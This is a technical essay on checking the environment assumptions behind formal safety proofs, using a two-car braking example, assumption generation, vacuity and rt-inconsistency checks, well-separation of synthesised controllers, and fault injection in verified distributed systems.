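| Assumption about the messages | The follower brakes within | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
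| Each arrives within 20 ms | 170 ms | 4.25 m |
| Each arrives within 100 ms (the delay bound) | 250 ms | 6.25 m |
| The newest one held is never more than 150 ms old | 250 ms | 6.25 m |
| Each arrives within 100 ms, except at most one of any two | 300 ms | 7.5 m |
| Each arrives within 100 ms, except at most two of any ten | 350 ms | 8.75 m |
| Each arrives within 500 ms | 650 ms | 16.25 m |

With the 20 ms bound, the cars could drive very close together, but the proof would not apply whenever the channel was busy. The 500 ms bound would hold in most congestion, but it requires a gap that other drivers may pull into, which would violate a different assumption. Limiting the age of the newest message requires no larger a gap than the delay bound and holds in more cases, so there is no reason to base the proof on the delay bound if the cars can synchronise their clocks.

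For the behaviour of other road users, this choice is partly a matter for public standards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to decide how hard the leading car may brake. The engineering association IEEE has done part of this work. Its standard 2846-2022 defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable behaviors" of other road users, according to IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains that these assumptions concern how other road users move, and are meant to make driving safer without constraining the vehicle needlessly. A recommended practice from 2024 discusses how to find suitable values, with the warning that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE amended the 2022 standard in 2025.

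### Computing the weakest sufficient assumption

The 150 ms limit on message age came from a short argument by hand. For some systems, a program can find the weakest sufficient assumption. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to an aeroplane that steers itself along a taxiway.

A camera photographs the taxiway, and a 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller uses these two estimates to steer the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 m of the centre line and may never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

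Nobody can write down a formal model of every picture the camera might take in every light. The team therefore verified only the controller and the plane's motion, which they call M₁, and asked which estimates M₁ can tolerate. In the simplest version they divided the position into left, centre and right, with the centre band reaching 2.7 m to either side of the line, and the heading into left, straight and right. The network then has nine possible outputs. M₁ turned out to be safe when every estimate is correct. Next, the team allowed any estimate at any moment, however wrong, and computed the assumption as follows:

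1. Combine M₁ with an error state that it enters whenever the plane breaks a limit. Hide every event that the assumption may not mention.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If M₁ can get there from some state without a further estimate, treat that state as an error too, because no network could prevent the failure from there.
3. Merge all the states that the same visible sequence of events can lead to. If any of them is an error, treat the merged state as an error, since the sequence does not guarantee safety.
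4. Add an extra state for sequences that M₁ never produces, and place no restriction on them.
5. Delete the error state and every step that leads to it.

What remains is a state machine that accepts exactly those sequences with which M₁ is sure to be safe.

The resulting assumption is weaker than requiring the network to be accurate. The plane starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead. If the network outputs "left of centre, turned right", the estimate is wrong, but the controller goes straight, as it would with the correct estimate. The assumption allows the network to repeat this mistake forever. If the network instead outputs "left of centre, pointing straight", the controller turns right, and the plane ends up in the right-hand band, pointing right. Going straight or turning right again would then break a limit, so the assumption allows only the three estimates that make the controller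 turn left.

The simplest version of M₁ has 99 states, and the program reduced it to an assumption with 7 states in less than a tenth of a second. With 101 bands for the position, the network has 303 possible outputs, M₁ has 92,709 states, and the assumption has 301. Computing that assumption took 82 seconds on a laptop.

Păsăreanu and colleagues computed the assumption in two forms. One refers to both the network's estimates and the plane's actual position. The plane cannot check this form in operation because it relies on the network to find its position. The other form refers only to the estimates, so a monitor can check it against the network's output. The team proved that restricting what an assumption can refer to either makes it stronger or leaves it unchanged. There could be cases where no assumption about the estimates alone is enough.

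The team also derived rules for single images from the form of the assumption that includes the actual position. For example, if the plane is in the right-hand band and pointing right, the network must give one of the three estimates just described. These rules are stronger than the assumption, but developers can test them on individual labelled images, without needing a whole sequence. The industrial partner uses them to help work out requirements for the network.

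The weakest sufficient assumption may still fail often. The team measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images and used them to calculate the probability that its estimates would violate the assumption within a given number of steps. They did this for two versions of the network. The probability approached 1 for both as the number of steps grew, but much more slowly for the more accurate version. A weaker assumption would allow the plane to become unsafe, so the developers have to improve the network or the controller, or accept that the plane will sometimes have to stop.

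The assumption is also the weakest only relative to M₁, in which the plane moves by whole bands and responds to each command the same way every time. The algorithm does not check whether M₁ is accurate. If a wet taxiway makes the plane slide, the plane may leave the tarmac even though the estimates satisfy the assumption.

### Learning assumptions from simulations

This algorithm needs a system that engineers can describe with a finite number of states, but many control systems work with continuous signals and complicated arithmetic. For these, *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) presents EPIcuRus, a tool that learns the assumption from examples. It works on models in Simulink, a language in which engineers draw a system as connected blocks.

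The tool first checks that the requirement holds for some inputs and fails for others, because otherwise there is no assumption to find. It then simulates the model on many inputs and labels each as a pass or a failure. A learning program looks for a formula that separates the two groups, and a model checker tests whether the requirement holds for every input that satisfies the formula. If it doesn't hold, the tool runs more simulations and tries again. The examples come from simulation because it is faster than model checking. On one component, a simulation took 0.9 seconds and a run of the model checker took about 21.

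Gaaloul and colleagues judge an assumption by how sound and how informative it is. It is sound if the requirement holds for every input that satisfies it, and it is more informative the more inputs it admits. The weakest sufficient assumption would be sound and as informative as possible, but in practice there is a trade-off, because informative assumptions tend to be complicated and model checkers often fail to reach a result for complicated formulas.

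The component just mentioned keeps a small satellite, ESAIL, pointing in the right direction. One requirement is that it command almost no torque when the satellite already points where it should. The component's algorithm had no fault, but it failed this requirement when the team checked it alone, because the check included inputs that the rest of the satellite would never supply. The team and the satellite's engineers wrote an assumption that excludes such inputs. It is a formula with ten terms, most of which multiply one measured quantity by another. The model checker could neither prove nor refute that this assumption was sufficient for the component to meet the requirement. It could prove that a much simpler assumption was sufficient, but that one, which limits sums of the satellite's rotation speeds, also excludes harmless inputs.

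Users of the tool can prioritize either informativeness or soundness. It learned formulas close to the engineers' own when users prioritized informativeness, but found a simpler, sound assumption in about six hours when they required a proof. The learning method found a sound assumption for 31 of 32 combinations of requirements and input shapes, compared with 26 for an earlier method and 22 for random search. Without the final proof, an assumption only describes a pattern in a set of simulations, so engineers should treat it as a suggestion and not use it as a premise until someone has proved the guarantee from it.

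### Weak, readable and cheap to monitor

An assumption must also be useful after release. In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) asks for assumptions that are as weak as possible, that people can understand, and that the system can check efficiently while it runs, ideally with an amount of computation that does not grow with the length of the record. The assumption should also fail some time before the requirement does, so that the system can still react.

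In Seshia's main example, a driverless car travels at 20 m/s past a slow line of five cars, any of which might pull out. The car needs 40 m to stop. The assumption is that, of the two cars within that distance, one moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the other at less than 0.5 m/s. The three cars farther ahead may do anything. The car checks this assumption every few milliseconds, which takes two comparisons, and a passenger could understand it. The limits in the example are too high, which shows why Seshia would like a program to derive them. The calculation allows two seconds for the stop, but a car that brakes evenly from 20 m/s over 40 m needs four, so the neighbouring cars have longer to drift across.

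Seshia describes a program of this kind for a simpler problem, in which cars move between the squares of a grid. One car has to keep another in view, while a third may cut in between them. The program first builds a graph of all the ways the other cars can force a failure. It then looks for a set of moves that, if forbidden, would cut every path from the start to a failure. The assumption is that the other cars never make these moves. The program uses only rules about two consecutive moments, so that the assumption is easy to monitor. It cuts each path at least T steps before the failure to leave time for a warning.

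Both restrictions make the assumption stronger than the proof requires. A rule about two moments cannot allow a move that earlier events made harmless. An early cut also forbids moves even though the other cars might have done nothing wrong afterward. The result is also hard to read, since even this small grid produces three rules that list the exact squares of all three cars. Seshia adds that the method is hard to apply to large problems and uses a highly simplified model of the sensors.

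The limit on the age of messages in the two-car example is weak, readable and easy to check, since the follower only has to compare its clock with one timestamp. But it gives no advance warning, because the leader may already have been braking for 150 ms when the newest message becomes more than 150 ms old. The follower could raise the alarm at 100 ms instead and gain 50 ms, but this would cause false alarms. For example, if every message takes 60 ms, the newest message is 110 ms old by the time the next one arrives, so the follower would raise the alarm even though the delay bound holds and the gap of 6.25 m is safe.

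## Checking that the assumptions can all hold together

Assumptions that are weak, readable and easy to monitor can still contradict one another. Engineers can look for contradictions before building the vehicle, using several checks that differ in how much effort they take and which conflicts they reveal. The two-car example shows these differences once we add the earlier signature check. The follower's radio unit spends at least 120 ms checking each message before passing it on, but the delay bound still requires every message to arrive within 100 ms.

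### A run that satisfies every assumption

A satisfiability check searches for one run that makes all the assumptions true. *LTLGuard* (2026) presents a tool that uses small language models to translate written requirements into temporal logic, and it describes the two possible results of the check. If the formulas are consistent, the checker returns a run that satisfies them; otherwise it returns an unsatisfiable core, a smaller group of the formulas that is already contradictory. In the two-car example, the smallest core consists of the delay bound, the signature check and the assumption that the leader sends its state every 50 ms. The engineers can therefore look for the contradiction in these three and leave aside the assumptions about tyres and brakes.

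Engineers can also write the run by hand. The earlier run on paper, with a gap of 10 m and messages that take 40 ms, proved the original assumptions consistent, but it breaks the signature assumption because 40 ms is less than 120 ms. Writing a run by hand works for any kind of model, though failing to find one doesn't prove that the assumptions contradict each other.

The run that the checker returns is worth reading. For the original two-car model, the checker might return a run in which both cars drive at 25 m/s forever. This run satisfies every assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumptions can all hold when the leader brakes. Engineers can ask for a more useful run by also requiring that the leader brakes, a message reports the braking, and both cars stop.

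### Trying to prove something false

Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so engineers can check for a contradiction by using a prover to try to derive an obvious falsehood, such as 0 = 1. Mei and Douglas use a variant of this test on theorems that AI agents prove in Lean. A program replaces the conclusion of a proved theorem with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the same proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. The test takes little extra work because it reuses an existing proof, but it can therefore miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use.

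Mei and Douglas combine this test with a numerical check and with language models that compare each theorem with its source. On a set of formulas about special functions, the combination accepted 105 statements, 5 of them wrong, while GPT-5.5 alone accepted 178, 28 of them wrong. The combination also flagged 45% of the correct statements, which someone then has to review. The figures don't show how much the placeholder test contributed.

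Refuting a theorem does not show that its premises conflict. *Ax-Prover* (2025) reports a machine-translated theorem whose conclusion is that four different single-digit primes add up to 190, and calls its premises contradictory. But 2, 3, 5 and 7 satisfy the premises, and the theorem is false because they add up to 17.

Engineers can tell these cases apart by trying to prove both the statement and its negation. If both attempts succeed, the premises are contradictory. *Spec-Harness* (2026) does this for specifications of Java methods written by language models. It runs the two attempts in parallel and, when a specification relies on helper methods with their own contracts, counts the result only if exactly one attempt succeeds. If neither succeeds within 300 seconds, the result is undecided. Failing to derive a contradiction such as 0 = 1 is also inconclusive, because the prover may only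 have needed more time. A run that satisfies all the assumptions proves that they can hold together.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and found 398 defects that a machine can certify. Fewer than half of these were contradictory hypotheses, because 199 were axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and others were theorems with a counterexample. Several of the versions are copies or revisions of the same benchmark, so the total does not give a defect rate.

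### Requirements that nothing triggers

A proof can be vacuous even if the assumptions are consistent, because the situation the requirement describes may never occur. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying the security of chips, gives the example requirement "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A system in which nobody ever sends a request satisfies this requirement.

The formal definition covers more than missing triggers. A model M satisfies a requirement φ vacuously if M satisfies φ and some part ψ of φ makes no difference to the result. To test this, a program replaces ψ first with "true" and then with "false", and compares the two verdicts. The part ψ makes no difference exactly when

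M ⊨ φ[ψ ← true] ⇔ M ⊨ φ[ψ ← false]

Suppose the requirement is that every request is followed by a grant, and ψ is "grant". If we replace ψ with "true", the requirement always holds. If we replace it with "false", every request would have to be followed by something impossible, so the requirement holds only if there are no requests. The two results therefore agree only in a system without requests.

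*Bounded Loops* (2026) traces this kind of check to papers by Beer and colleagues (2001) and Kupferman and Vardi (2003). It reports that commercial model checkers now run the check as a standard step after a successful verification, but that there is no equivalent for the hand-written checks developers place on the output of AI agents.

*Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) defines vacuity for a set of requirements, which engineers can check for vacuity before they have designed a system. *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which one requirement is that A never holds and another specifies what must happen whenever A holds. No system that satisfies the first can trigger the second. Langenfeld and colleagues compare such a requirement to dead code, which a programmer could delete without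 changing what the program does. The requirement may be superfluous, or one of the others may be wrong, and an engineer has to find out which.

In the two-car example with signatures, no message can ever arrive, so a vacuity check flags the requirement "when a message that the leader is braking arrives, the follower's brakes act within 100 ms". It does not flag the main property, that the gap never falls below zero. That property has no trigger, and replacing it with "false" changes the verdict because the model contains some situations, though only very early ones.

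A proof can also be empty because there is hardly anything to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve programming exercises in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using another research group's prompt. On one benchmark the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what the result must be. The expected results appeared only in test statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks when the program runs. The verifier had therefore proved properties such as termination, but not that the programs return the right answers.

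Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. Another 3.4% had a postcondition without such a reference, and some of those may be meaningful. The figures are low partly because the example in the prompt had no postcondition. When Vempaty and colleagues used their own software, which requires the reference, 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. They give the example of a specification for finding the largest number in a list that accepts any result of zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

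### Model time that stops

Engineers often describe timing with a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks. A state can limit how long the system may stay in it, and a step can require a clock to have reached a certain value. In the two-car model, a clock starts when the leader sends a message. The delay bound becomes a limit on the state in which the message is on its way, so the clock may not pass 100 ms in that state. The signature check becomes a condition on the step in which the message arrives, so that step can happen only once the clock has reached 120 ms.

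Suppose the leader starts to brake and sends a message at time 0. Under the limit, model time cannot pass 100 ms until the message has arrived, but the message cannot arrive until its clock reaches 120 ms. The leader can still send the message due at 100 ms, but this doesn't deliver the first one, so model time stops at 100 ms.

Up to that point the follower has kept its speed of 25 m/s and the leader has slowed at 6 m/s². The gap has closed by

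½ × 6 × 0.1² = 0.03 m

or 3 cm. If the leader starts to brake later than time 0, the gap closes even less before time stops. A model checker that examines every reachable situation therefore finds none in which the gap has closed by more than 3 cm. Given a starting gap of 5 cm, it reports that the cars never collide. It gives no counterexample and no warning, and the result looks the same as a genuine proof.

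To expose the fault, an engineer can ask the tool to prove that one second never passes. In a sound model the proof fails immediately, because any run that lasts a second is a counterexample. Here it succeeds, which clearly points to a fault in the model. The engineer can then try other durations. The tool refutes the claim that model time never reaches 90 ms and proves that it never passes 100 ms. Time therefore stops at 100 ms, the figure in the delay bound.

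To repair the model, the engineers have to decide what the delay bound measures. Suppose it covers only the radio link, and the signature check takes between 120 and 150 ms. The check needs an upper limit because no gap could be proved safe under the original assumption of "at least 120 ms". A message then reaches the follower's computer within 250 ms of being sent, and the follower brakes within 50 + 250 + 100 = 400 ms. The safe gap is 25 × 0.4 = 10 m, which is 200 times the gap that the contradictory model "proved" safe.

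Time can also fail to advance when there is always another step to take. If a model allows steps of 50 ms, 25 ms, 12.5 ms and so on, a run can take infinitely many of them without reaching 100 ms. Researchers call this a Zeno run, after the philosopher's paradoxes. A search for dead ends does not find it. The one-second test reveals the problem only if no run reaches one second, because a single run that does is enough to refute the claim that a second never passes.

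### Timing rules that clash after an event

With a small change to the example, the one-second test misses the contradiction. Suppose the radio unit saves computing time by checking signatures only on messages that report braking. As long as the leader doesn't brake, messages can arrive within 100 ms and time passes normally. If the leader brakes just after sending a message, the next one leaves 50 ms later and can't arrive within 100 ms. Time in the model therefore stops 150 ms after the braking began, when the gap has closed by only ½ × 6 × 0.15², or 6.75 cm, so the tool "proves" that a gap of 10 cm is safe.

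| Check | Signatures on every message | Signatures only on messages that report braking |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability check | Finds no run and returns the three conflicting assumptions | Returns a run in which the leader never brakes |
| Attempt to prove that one second never passes | Succeeds and exposes the fault | Fails, as it would in a sound model |
| Vacuity check on the response to a braking message | Flags the requirement | Flags the requirement |
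| Search for a state in which time cannot advance | Finds one at 100 ms | Finds one at most 150 ms after the leader starts to brake |

If only braking messages are signed, the assumptions are consistent, because a run without braking satisfies them. But like the rules about requests and repairs, they are not rt-consistent, because a history that has broken no rule can reach a point where every continuation breaks one. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011) named this defect in *rt-Inconsistency* and gave the first algorithm to check for it.

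Their example concerns a car's infrared lamps and a diagnostic request that can switch on and off:

- If the request is on while the lamps are off, the lamps may not stay off for more than another 10 seconds.
- Whenever the request is on, the lamps must stay off for the next 6 seconds.

Suppose the request is on from second 4 to second 10, and the lamps are off. The first rule requires them to be on after second 14. The second rule requires them to stay off until second 16, because the request was still on at second 10. Neither rule has been broken by second 14, but the lamps cannot satisfy both after that.

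Post and colleagues give two ways to resolve the conflict. The engineers can weaken the second rule so that it applies only if the request was not already on during the previous 10 seconds. Or they can add two rules requiring the request to stay on for at most 3 seconds and then stay off for at least 10. The lamps are then off for at most 3 + 6 = 9 seconds after the request begins, which leaves a second to spare. If the request comes from outside the system, these two rules are new environment assumptions, like the added rule about repairs.

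The algorithm translates each requirement into a kind of timed automaton, combines the automata into one that satisfies all the requirements, and searches it for a dead end. Post and colleagues proved that, if the requirements are consistent, they are rt-inconsistent exactly when a dead end exists. The path to the dead end shows engineers which sequence of events causes the conflict.

They tried it on six sets of requirements from car projects at Bosch, the German parts supplier. Each set described one software component and had already passed a thorough review. All six were consistent, but three were rt-inconsistent, and the engineers responsible confirmed and corrected the errors. The three faulty sets had only 9 or 10 requirements each, yet correcting one meant adding seven requirements, changing five and deleting two. Finding and fixing the faults took between half a day and a day per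 set. Six sets from one company are too few to estimate how common such faults are in industry, but they show that expert review and a satisfiability check can both miss them.

The search took 37 seconds for the set with 9 requirements and an hour and 16 minutes for one with 10. On the largest set, with 17, the model checker ran out of memory. Langenfeld and colleagues, a team from Freiburg and Bosch, therefore developed a method that can check small groups of timing requirements, such as every pair, with each group checked together with all the requirements that do not involve time. Each group has its own limit on time and memory, so engineers get partial results even if the full set is too large to check.

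Checking timing requirements in pairs misses conflicts that arise only when three are combined. Any two of the three conflicting assumptions in the two-car example are consistent, so a plain consistency check on pairs finds no conflict. But a check for rt-inconsistency finds the conflict between the delay bound and the signature check, because once a message is in transit, no continuation of the run can satisfy both.

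Langenfeld and colleagues also explain why such a conflict may survive testing. If one part of a program switches an output on to meet one requirement, and another part keeps it off to meet a second, the actual output depends on which part runs last. The program works most of the time, and testers see the fault only if the inputs change at exactly the wrong moments.

All these checks need requirements that a program can read. In *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, Post and Hoenicke report a feasibility study at Bosch in which engineers wrote requirements in fixed sentence patterns. Software translated the sentences into logic and checked them for consistency, rt-consistency and vacuity.

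### Comparing one component's assumptions with another's guarantees

When several suppliers build a system, each component's environment includes the other components. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* gives the example of a fridge that can preserve food only if the plug supplies power without interruption. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) suggests treating the assumptions of communicating components as a protocol between them. To check compatibility, engineers have to prove each component's assumptions from the other components' guarantees and the assumptions about the world outside the system.

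Suppose the leader's supplier guarantees that a message goes on air within 20 ms of the leader's computer sending it, and the network operator guarantees delivery within another 90 ms. Together these guarantees allow a delay of 110 ms, which exceeds the follower's bound. This conflict is milder than the one caused by a leader that collects four messages before sending them, which made the follower's assumption false in every environment. Here every message might still arrive in time, but the guarantees do not ensure it. The follower's supplier could accept a bound of 110 ms. The follower would then brake within 260 ms, and the safe gap would grow from 6.25 to 6.5 m.

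Guarantees that depend on one another need more care. The network operator might promise punctual delivery as long as no car sends more than 20 messages a second, while the leader's supplier promises to stay below that limit as long as the follower doesn't request repeats. The follower requests repeats only when messages are late. If the network is congested when the cars meet, the follower requests repeats, the leader exceeds the limit and the messages stay late. No component has broken its contract, because each contract's condition is false. Engineers have to show that the conditions hold at the start and that, as long as they have held so far, every component meets its guarantee for one more step.

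The comparison also depends on the contracts defining their quantities the same way. A program that finds "delay ≤ 100 ms" in both contracts will report a match, even if one figure covers only the radio interface, as 3GPP's does, and the other covers the whole trip between the two computers.

### Controllers that win by breaking an assumption

A controller generated from a specification may satisfy it by making an assumption false, as the maze robot did by parking in the other robot's corner. Maoz and Ringert found the same problem with their forklift. They assumed that the station sensor's reading does not change while the forklift stands still, and that a forklift moving forward eventually leaves the station. An early controller drove the forklift forward at a station and, if the forklift was still there one step later, stopped it forever. The reading could then no longer change, so the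 second assumption was false and the forklift no longer had to deliver anything.

Maoz and Ringert found the cause by having the synthesis tool label each of the controller's steps with the reason for it, such as preventing an assumption from coming true. That controller had 80 states. A later one had 3,412, too many for them to inspect by hand.

A specification is well-separated if the system can never force its environment to break an assumption. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, describe how a program checks this before it generates a controller:

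1. Keep all the assumptions about the environment.
2. Remove every restriction on what the system may do.
3. Replace the system's goal with "false", which it can never achieve.
4. Ask the synthesis tool whether the system can still win from any situation that can arise.

The system cannot achieve its goal, so it can win only if the environment breaks an assumption. If it can win, the specification is not well-separated. The program can also report which assumptions are responsible and whether the system can win from every starting situation or only from some later one.

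Maoz and Ringert (2016) introduced the method in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic with comparatively fast synthesis. Maoz and Ringert applied their tool to 79 specifications and found that the defect was common. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, later showed how to generate controllers that never prevent an assumption from coming true, even when the specification allows it.

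Conner and colleagues found that an assumption meant to make a robot persistent could have the opposite effect. Their simulated robot delivers objects, and its movements can fail. They wanted to assume that if the robot keeps trying to move, it eventually succeeds. They added a flag that switches on when the robot tries to move and stays on until a movement succeeds, and assumed that, again and again, either the flag is off or a movement succeeds. But the controller decides whether to try again. After a failed movement, one generated controller looped through three states, repeatedly trying to put an object down and never trying to move. The flag stayed on and no movement could succeed, so the assumption was false and the robot no longer had to finish its delivery.

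A well-separation check can show that a specification allows a controller to force the environment to violate the assumptions, but not whether the generated controller does so. A controller can also fail to reach its goal when no assumption is broken, for example because its requirement counts each failed attempt as acceptable. Conner and colleagues therefore also check the controller for dead ends and for loops from which it can no longer reach the goal. If a specification is not well-separated, their software only reports the problem, but it will not build a robot program from a controller that fails the second check. A controller that passes may still never finish its task, because it can stay forever in a loop that it could have left.

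### Undecidable sets and conflicts outside the model

The radio part of the two-car model uses only clocks that run at the same speed and comparisons with fixed numbers. For models like this, the search for stopped time always finishes in principle, although the largest Bosch set shows that the computer may run out of memory first. Once engineers add continuously changing speeds and positions, no algorithm can decide for every such model whether it reaches a dead end. Engineers can still prove a particular model consistent by finding a run on paper, or contradictory by deriving 0 = 1, but they may find neither.

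Gopinath identifies a similar limit for specifications that state both what a system must be able to do and what it may do. Every required behaviour must also be permitted, which Gopinath writes as L_min ⊆ L_max, where L_min is the set of required behaviours and L_max is the set of permitted ones. There may be no general procedure for deciding whether one set of behaviours contains another. Even if the condition holds, there may be no system that can meet both demands in its actual environment.

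The checks also cover only what is in the model. At Bosch, turning the existing requirements into formulas took a long series of consultations with the engineers who had written them, and an error at this stage can hide a conflict or create one. The checks can also miss a conflict when nobody has formalised the document that contains it. If the signature check appears only in the security team's plans, for example, the environment model contains the delay bound but not the assumption that contradicts it. Every check then passes, and the proof permits a gap of 6.25 m. On the road, every message takes at least 120 ms and so breaks the delay bound. If the radio link takes up to 100 ms and the signature check another 120 ms, the follower may start braking 370 ms after the leader, so it needs a gap of 9.25 m.

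## Gathering evidence before release that the world fits the model

An engineer who timed messages between two real cars would have noticed the signature check even if no document mentioned it. To find out whether consistent assumptions hold on the road, engineers have to measure the assumed quantities or deliberately disturb the system. For small models, they can also calculate how much disturbance the system tolerates.

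### Why consistent assumptions turn out false

Some assumptions are false from the start because the modeller simplified. The two-car model has one delay bound for every road, although a lorry between the cars can weaken the signal. Others hold in every trial but fail later in conditions the trials didn't include, such as a long tunnel or a motorway on the first day of the holidays.

The world also changes after release. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, warns that the environments of autonomous systems evolve, may change abruptly and may include adversaries. It concludes that a safety argument is useful only in its intended context. A software update to the leader's radio would change that context for the two cars.

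Heavy load on the radio channel is hard to guard against because it affects every car at once. Engineers often protect a system from a broken part by adding a spare, but messages from a second radio on the same congested channel would be delayed as much as those from the first. An adversary can also jam the channel at the worst moment. Jamming it for 200 ms just as the leader brakes blocks only three or four messages, but at a gap of 6.25 m the cars collide.

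A system can also change its surroundings when it is widely used. In a trial with one leader, the channel carries 20 messages a second. If 200 cars within radio range each send at that rate, the channel has to carry 4,000 a second. The trial's result may have been accurate, but it no longer describes conditions on the road.

### Measuring the assumed quantity

Engineers have to measure the same quantity that the assumption describes. For the delay bound, this is the time a message takes to get from the leader's computer to the follower's, through both radio units, while other transmitters fill the channel as they would in heavy traffic. Engineers also have to allow for clock error, because if the two clocks may differ by 5 ms, a message that seems to take 97 ms may have taken 102 ms.

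Suppose the engineers want to show that at most one message in a million is late. If each message is late with probability p, independently of the others, then n messages all arrive on time with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so the engineers need three million on-time messages in a row to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. The leader sends 72,000 messages an hour, so the trial takes about 42 hours of driving.

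Congestion makes the delays dependent on one another. If traffic conditions typically last a minute, 42 hours of driving contain only 2,500 independent samples. The same calculation then supports a much weaker claim, that at most one minute in about 830 contains a late message.

The overall rate of late messages can also be misleading because drivers brake most in the traffic that congests the channel. Suppose all late messages occur in dense traffic, which makes up 1% of driving time. One late message in a million overall then means one in 10,000 in dense traffic. If half of all hard braking also happens there, the first message reporting the braking is late once in 20,000 times, fifty times the overall rate. Engineers therefore need a separate trial in dense traffic. If the delay bound fails there, they can prove the guarantee from a weaker bound or exclude dense traffic from the operating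 domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work.

### Injecting faults

Measurements tell engineers how often an assumption fails. To learn what the system does when it fails, they can inject faults by delaying, dropping, repeating or altering messages on purpose. In the two-car example, if the actual gap is g metres and the leader brakes just after sending a message, the next message can take up to

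g/25 − 0.15 seconds

to arrive before the cars touch. This is 100 ms for a gap of 6.25 m and 250 ms for a gap of 10 m. Engineers can increase the delay step by step in a simulator or on a track with a soft dummy car. If the cars touch at a shorter delay than the formula predicts, another assumption is false as well, perhaps the one about the brakes.

*The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, by Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, draws on ten years of robustness tests of more than 25 systems at Carnegie Mellon University. The team replays messages recorded during a normal run, alters values in them, and checks whether the software crashes or violates an invariant, a condition that must always hold, such as a speed limit. Only one of the commercial and defence systems discussed in the paper, an unmanned ground vehicle, came with a concrete safety specification.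 The team found 27 bugs in that vehicle, 22 of them only because they checked invariants.

Some of the bugs concerned timing. Where the documentation did not specify how often a component should send messages, the testers estimated a limit from normal behaviour, for example three times the longest normal interval. They used this rough rule to find potential infinite loops in the ground vehicle. Zizyte and colleagues point out that a component that sends messages too rarely invalidates the timing analysis behind the safety argument, even if the link to an accident is indirect.

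In the drone software ArduPilot, the testers found a fault without injecting anything. The speed in each direction stayed within the limit, but the combined speed did not. For example, a drone that flies at 4 m/s north and 4 m/s east is moving at 5.7 m/s, which exceeds a limit of 5 m/s. The testers also found that one part of a robot that assists people could hit another part. The developers did not fix the fault, and such a collision later damaged the robot's gripper beyond repair. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires both fault injection and monitoring in operation.

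### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for false assumptions in software that already had machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several servers, which must stay consistent even if some crash or the network loses data. The team studied three research prototypes, each with 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of the same service on several servers. Chapar stores data and guarantees that users never see an effect without its cause, such as a reply without the request it answers.

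The team read the code and specifications, disturbed the network and the disks while the systems ran, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the operating system's network and file functions. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The team found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, despite spending more than eight months looking for them.

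| What the developers assumed | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One read from a network connection returns a whole request (Verdi) | The read returned part of a request | The server crashed |
| The network never loses or repeats packets (Chapar) | The servers used UDP, a protocol that allows both | Old updates overwrote newer ones, and some updates never appeared |
| A packet can be any size (Verdi) | A server that had missed about 2,500 requests asked for all of them at once | The main server failed to send them and stopped answering clients |
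| Log entries on disk are always complete (Verdi) | A crash left part of an entry | The server crashed every time it tried to recover |
| If a file does not open, it does not exist (Verdi) | A temporary error, such as a lack of memory, prevented the file from opening | The server ignored its saved data and returned wrong results |
| If the verifier reports no errors, the proof succeeded (IronFleet) | The prover had crashed, which only a later message reported | The build tool accepted any program, even one that asserted "false" |

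Chapar's developers replied that its guarantee holds as long as the network has the properties stated in their model. This is correct, so the two network bugs are external violations, because UDP does not provide those properties. The developers suggested several repairs, including replacing UDP and adding acknowledgements.

IronFleet's developers disputed one of the specification bugs. Applications usually expect a system like this to execute each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet's program did so, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable duplicate removal, and the program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about this and that their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

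Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool to look for such gaps. It disables random pieces of code and checks whether the program still verifies. Engineers could do the same with the follower, for example by deleting the code that discards out-of-date messages. If the proof still succeeds, it does not depend on that code, and they should find out why.

The shim layers, specifications and auxiliary tools typically had only a few hundred lines of code. Developers can test these parts without retesting the verified program, and the team's own test kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One of the three it misses occurs in Verdi when a server has fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The main server then runs out of stack memory in code generated from the verified program. The proof did not cover memory use, so it implicitly assumed there would always be enough memory.

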